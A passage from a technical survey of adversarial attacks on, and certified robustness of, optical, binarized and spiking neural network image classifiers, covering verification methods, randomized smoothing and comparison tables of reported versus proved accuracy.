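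Attacks that do not need the random matrix U gave mixed results. The strongest query attack changes blocks of pixels by the full budget of 8/256 and keeps the best combination. Within 15,000 queries per image, it fooled the ordinary network on every image. It fooled a network with a simulated optical layer on 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of CIFAR-100 images. When Cappelli and colleagues tested the components separately, the random matrix alone barely lowered the attack's success rate. Converting the features to zeros and ones lowered it by 20 percentage points, and combining the two lowered it by 40. As in binarized networks, the conversion can prevent the attacker's search from detecting small improvements.

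The network also resisted transfer attacks better than the ordinary one. The training method alone caused this, and networks trained the same way without the optical layer did better than those with it.

Later that year Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021), in *ROPUST*, conceded that hiding the matrix alone gives less robustness than adversarial training. They replaced the final classifier in nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an optical one. Accuracy under AutoAttack, adapted with the same kind of random stand-in for U, rose for all nine. But under the Square attack, retraining an ordinary final layer on clean images gave the same gain, so the optical hardware did not cause the improvement against that attack.

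Cappelli and colleagues also tested attackers with partial knowledge of U, the optical layer's matrix. In a simplified model, the attacker used a blend of U and a random matrix, and even crude knowledge of U removed most of the protection. An attack using a real recovery algorithm did less damage, and the defended networks stayed more accurate than the originals. Cappelli and colleagues explain that the algorithm finds a matrix that reproduces the optical layer's outputs but can differ from U.

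That difference should matter less than they suggest. Multiplying a row of U by a complex number of length 1 changes the matrix but leaves |Ux|² and its gradient unchanged for every x. An attacker who used the recovered matrix in both the forward and backward passes of the layer should therefore get a useful gradient. The *ROPUST* attack replaced U with the recovered matrix only in the backward pass.

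### Attacks on optical networks

Computing with light does not by itself protect a neural network from adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022) built a one-layer classifier from Mach–Zehnder interferometers, which split a beam of light, shift the phase of one part and recombine the two. A mesh of these devices can multiply a vector by any matrix. The classifier was 91.3% accurate on MNIST and 83.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

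The attack lowered the score of the correct class, raised that of the runner-up, and penalized large changes to the image. It fooled the classifier on 84% of 200 correctly classified digits and 88% of 200 clothing pictures. When the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong class, the rates were 61.87% and 50%. Such vulnerability is expected of any linear classifier, since the gradient is the same for every image. The result is weak evidence about the noise in larger optical systems, which *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) lists as a challenge for every photonic platform.

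In *The Unlikely Hero*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2024) present the imperfections of photonic chips as a built-in defence against "adversarial attacks" on the stored weights, not the input. The attacker uses gradients to choose up to 100 bits to flip in the memory that holds the weights. In ordinary binary storage, flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight can turn −3 into 5. Some photonic chips instead represent a weight as a row of ones followed by zeros, so 4 becomes 11110000, and flipping any one bit changes the value by only 1.

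This format needs 15 bits for a 4-bit weight, so Lu and colleagues use it only for the most sensitive weights and leave out zeros that carry no information. After an attack, checksums identify damaged groups of weights, and the chip resets them to safer values. Lu and colleagues report nearly full accuracy after bit flips, with less than 3% extra memory. The method protects stored weights, so it does not defend against attacks that alter the input image.

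## Proofs of robustness for binarized, spiking and noisy networks, 2018 to 2026

A proof of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, so no stronger attack can overturn it. For each image, an exact verifier either proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label or produces one that does. The share of test images that are correctly classified and proved robust is then the true robust accuracy. Methods that need less computation calculate bounds on the network's output. They can fail to prove that a robust image is robust, so they give only a lower bound on robust accuracy.

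Ordinary networks are hard to verify exactly. If the perturbation budget allows a ReLU unit's input to be either positive or negative, the verifier has two cases to consider, and n such units give up to 2ⁿ cases. Verifiers for ordinary networks also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) point to adversarial examples they had built for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust. A binarized network avoids this problem because its units only count, which computers can do without rounding. Proofs are harder for spiking networks because each neuron's potential carries over from one time step to the next. A network with random parts has no single output to verify, so a proof has to be about probabilities.

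### Turning a binarized network into a formula

Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated a whole binarized network into a logical formula without any approximation. Their smallest example is a unit with two inputs, each −1 or +1, and weights of 1 and −1. After adding a bias and rescaling, it computes

z = 0.06(x₁ − x₂ − 0.4) + 0.1

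and outputs 1 if z ≥ 0. That happens when x₁ − x₂ is at least −1.27. Since x₁ − x₂ can only be −2, 0 or 2, the rule is the same as x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1, and the awkward decimals disappear. Let a mean "x₁ is +1", b mean "x₂ is +1" and v mean "the output is 1". The unit is then off only when a is false and b is true, which three clauses express:

(not v) or a or (not b)

v or (not a)

v or b

To test robustness, the verifier adds the attacker's goal and limits to the formula. Suppose a and b are both true, so the output is 1, and the attacker may flip one input. The attacker's goal is to make v false, which requires a to be false and b to be true. That takes one flip, so the solver finds an adversarial example. If a starts true and b starts false, the same goal takes two flips, so the formula has no solution. This proves the unit robust at that input.

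A unit with more inputs becomes a count, such as "at least 50 of these 100 conditions hold". Narodytska and colleagues wrote the count as clauses, using extra variables that record whether at least j of the first i conditions hold. The unit in this example needs about 5,000 extra variables. Joining the formulas of all the units gives a formula for the network.

Their network had four hidden layers, one of 200 units and three of 100, and was 95.7% accurate on MNIST. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. For each of three datasets, they picked 200 images that the network classified correctly and gave the logic solver 300 seconds per image. On MNIST it settled 180 to 191 of the 200, depending on the size of the perturbation allowed, while an integer-programming solver settled 130 to 165. Khalil and colleagues attribute the logic solvers' advantage to the task, which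 is only to decide whether an adversarial example exists, not to find the best one.

Narodytska and colleagues tried to prove robustness for 200 images of MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds, a dataset on which the network had 70% accuracy. With a perturbation budget of one brightness level out of 255, their best method proved 138 images robust and found adversarial examples for 53. With five levels, it proved 4 robust, found adversarial examples for 112 and ran out of time on 84. Five levels is about 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, a fifteenth of the usual MNIST budget. The network had no adversarial training, so these results reflect its inherent robustness, which was poor.

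### Networks trained for fast verification

Jia and Rinard sped up verification by changing both the solver and the network. Their solver keeps a running tally instead of expanding counts into clauses, and it fixes a unit's output as soon as the tally determines it. This made verification more than a hundred times faster.

They also trained networks to be easier for the solver to verify. Setting most weights to zero helps, but earlier methods left the convolutional layers dense. On a small MNIST network, spreading the zeros evenly over the layers cut the average solving time from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, with about the same total share of zeros. They also penalized high thresholds, because a solver can check "at least 3 of 100" faster than "at least 50 of 100". On a larger CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, this penalty cut the average time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds, but clean accuracy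 fell from 53.9% to 35.2%.

The next table compares the larger of their two main designs, which has four convolutional and three fully connected layers, with ordinary ReLU networks of the same design. Both kinds were trained for robustness. The figures for the ordinary networks come from an earlier study, which verified only the first 1,000 test images.

| Accuracy (%) | Binarized, clean | Binarized, verified | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, verified | Ordinary, unsettled |
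|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.46 | 91.68 | 98.95 | 95.6 | 0 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 96.36 | 77.59 | 97.54 | 59.6 | 24.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 47.35 | 30.49 | 61.41 | 41.4 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.00 | 22.55 | 42.81 | 19.8 | 5.4 |

Verifying an image took 0.11 to 0.18 seconds on average for the binarized networks and 157 to 422 seconds for the ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard call the verified accuracy comparable in most cases, which overstates how well the binarized networks did. The last column gives the share of images on which the ordinary network's verifier timed out, and these images count as not robust. On MNIST at 0.3, they could account for the binarized network's whole lead. A smaller ordinary network, with timeouts on only 1% of images, had 80.68% verified accuracy at that budget. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the smaller ordinary network reached 45.93%, about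 15 points more than the best binarized one. Binarization therefore made robustness much faster to prove but did not increase it.

Exact verification also measures how much an attack misses. Jia and Rinard first trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD at 8/255 using the clipped straight-through gradient, the usual choice for binarized networks. The network had 22.79% accuracy under PGD with that gradient, but its true robust accuracy was 11.13%, so about half the images it still classified correctly under PGD had adversarial examples. They then used the smoother derivative of tanh, adjusted its steepness before each epoch to make PGD as strong as possible, and added adversarial examples from the verifier late in training. This narrowed the gap, with 26.41% accuracy under PGD and 22.55% true robust accuracy. Ordinary networks have such gaps too. On MNIST at 0.3, the smaller ordinary network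 had 92.05% accuracy under PGD, at least 10 points above its true robust accuracy.

Jia and Rinard also verified a pair of MNIST networks that gives a label only when both networks agree. An attacker then has to make both give the same wrong label. At ε = 0.3, this was possible for 17.21% of the test images, compared with 22.41% for the better network alone. Clean accuracy fell from 96.36% to 93.32%. Because the robustness gain was verified, it does not depend on the strength of an attack.

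### Bounds through time for spiking networks

*Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapts two methods for computing bounds on ordinary networks to spiking networks. The simpler one, S-IBP, tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron's potential can reach. In this paper's neurons, the potential resets to zero after a spike.

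Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and keeps 0.9 of its potential from one step to the next, and an attacker can set its input at each step anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. At step 1 the potential is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the neuron doesn't fire. At step 2 it is between 0.855 and 1.045, so the neuron may or may not fire. If it fires, it carries nothing forward, and if it doesn't, it carries up to 0.9. The potential at step 3 is therefore between 0.45 and 1.45, and these bounds stay the same at every later step. Over ten steps, the bounds allow anything from 0 to 9 spikes, while the neuron actually fires 3 to 5 times.

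S-CROWN, the tighter method, works backward from the output and keeps track of how each spike depends on the potential. It encloses the jump at the threshold between two straight lines. At step 2 in the example, the spike s and the potential V satisfy

0 ≤ s ≤ (V − 0.855) / 0.145

For a potential near 0.855, the upper bound on the output is then close to 0, whereas S-IBP's upper bound is a full spike. S-CROWN's bounds still loosen over time. Liang and colleagues ran their networks for ten steps but got the best results when they computed the bounds over only three steps during training.

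They used the S-CROWN bound as the training loss and tested the networks with a gradient attack on 300 images per dataset. The largest improvement was on MNIST, with a convolutional network and an attack budget of 0.19. Error under attack fell by 37.7 percentage points, from 50.7% to 13.0%, while error on clean images rose from 0.3% to 4.0%. On recordings of digits from an event camera, the largest reduction was 37.0 points, with a 3.0-point rise in error on clean recordings. Gains on Fashion-MNIST were smaller, and at the smallest budget the newly trained convolutional network had 22.0% error, against 19.7% for the original.

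These results come from an attack, and Liang and colleagues state that their bounds do not guarantee robustness for such images. Each pixel fires at random, so any pattern of input spikes can occur, and the bounds hold only for the random draws used to compute them. The attack was probably also weak, since an undefended MNIST network kept 49% accuracy at a budget of 0.19.

Other researchers verify spiking networks by checking every state that the network can reach. According to *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), the common limitation of earlier work of this kind is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons with ten possible potentials each have 10²⁰ joint states. Researchers mostly use this method to check simple behaviours, such as whether a neuron keeps firing under constant input.

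### Randomized smoothing

Noise makes a single output unpredictable, but the average over many noisy runs can be stable enough to support a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first tight guarantee of this kind. Randomized smoothing takes any classifier f, adds random noise η to each value of the input, and returns the most likely label:

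g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

In practice, g is a majority vote over many noisy copies. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The formula describes the worst possible classifier, which has a flat border at right angles to the perturbation. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the border is 1.28σ away, and the attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies cross it.

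The guarantee holds for any f, whatever its size or design, so it is not evidence for one architecture over another. It also requires many samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74, which at this noise level would take about four trillion copies, all with the same label.

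### Certificates from random input coding

Poisson coding already supplies noise, since each pixel fires at random with a probability equal to its brightness. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, used this noise to derive the first certificate for spiking networks. With one time step, raising a pixel's brightness by δ changes whether it fires in only a fraction δ of the random draws. The probability of any class can therefore change by at most the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation. The predicted label cannot change if this norm is below (p_A − p_B)/2, where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely classes.

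For T time steps they proved a radius of

(p_A − 0.5) / (T · 3^(T−1))

At T = 4 the denominator is 108, so even p_A = 0.95 gives a radius of only 0.0042, enough to cover a change of one brightness level in one pixel. Mukhoty and colleagues expected that a better proof could improve the bound, and their own one-step argument is enough to do this. If a pixel changes by δ, each of its T draws changes with probability at most δ. The class probabilities therefore change by at most T times the ℓ1 length of the perturbation, and the denominator can be T. At T = 4 and p_A = 0.95, the radius becomes 0.11, or 28 brightness levels in total across the image. This radius, and the maximum of 0.5 for any such certificate, are tiny compared with the ℓ1 length of 96 that results from changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

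They estimated p_A from 100 random encodings per image. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training had 72.48% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1/108 and 37.01% at 0.45/108. Adversarial training raised the accuracy at 0.45/108 only to 38.78%. At the same radius, certified accuracy was 41.18% on SVHN, 24.52% on 100 ImageNet classes and 18.49% on CIFAR-100. An image can be certified at 0.45/108 only if all 100 encodings get the same label.

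Mukhoty and colleagues use the certificate to explain why Poisson-coded networks resist attacks. It explains part of the pattern, since their networks lost robustness as T grew. But the proof does not rely on spiking neurons, so an ordinary network with the same random input would get the same guarantee. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* also treats the input noise as a key reason these networks have higher robustness and lower clean accuracy.

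Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RSC-SNN*, replaced Poisson coding with Gaussian noise. They describe the two as equivalent, but Poisson coding has variance x(1 − x) for a pixel of brightness x, so it adds no noise to a pure black or white pixel. Constant Gaussian noise satisfies the conditions of randomized smoothing, so a majority vote over many draws would have a certified ℓ2 radius. Their main results are accuracies under attack. With σ = 0.5, a small CIFAR-10 network kept 58.94% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 48.93% when the attack averaged over the noise.

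### Could a chip's own noise carry a certificate?

In principle it could, if the noise enters early and has a known distribution. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix W, and the circuit adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every output. A perturbation of length r moves the outputs by at most ‖W‖r, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A majority vote over repeated runs is then safe up to

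σΦ⁻¹(p_A) / ‖W‖

Noise in later layers does not invalidate the proof, because everything after the first layer counts as the base classifier f. The designer also only needs to guarantee a minimum σ, since any additional independent noise can count as part of f.

Real chips meet these conditions poorly. Repeated runs do not average over programming noise, which is the same in every run. Lammie and colleagues describe read noise whose size does not depend on the input, but its effect on the current grows with the input, so an attacker who changes the image also changes the noise. A certificate would need measurements of the first layer's noise, including rare extreme values, that stay valid as the chip ages. The vote would also multiply energy use. With σ = 0.1 and ‖W‖ = 2, the radius would be about 0.12 if all 1,000 runs agreed.

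No certificate based on a physical chip's own noise seems to have appeared by 2026. The closest work concerns noise that the developer controls. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks whose weights are random by design. Wang and colleagues, who keep spiking neurons away from their thresholds, also make the neurons fire at random. They support the use of random firing with attack experiments.

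### Proved and claimed accuracy

The next table compares the accuracies under attack that researchers once reported with the best proved accuracies for networks of a similar type. The networks in each row differ in size and training.

| Network, data and budget | Reported under attack | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Binarized, MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 78% (FGSM) | 77.6%, with adversarial training |
| Binarized, CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 78.0% (PGD) | 22.6%, with adversarial training |
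| Spiking with random input, CIFAR-10 | 37.7% (PGD, 8/255 per pixel) | 37.0%, total change of 0.0042 |
| Spiking, MNIST, ε = 1 | about 91% (PGD) | None |

The match in the first row is a coincidence, because other attacks had already lowered both reported figures for binarized networks, to 39% and 0.01%. The network with 22.6% proved accuracy classifies only 35% of clean images correctly. Both figures in the third row come from Mukhoty and colleagues, who used the same training method for each, but the PGD attack could change the image by a total of 96, about 23,000 times as much as their certificate allows.
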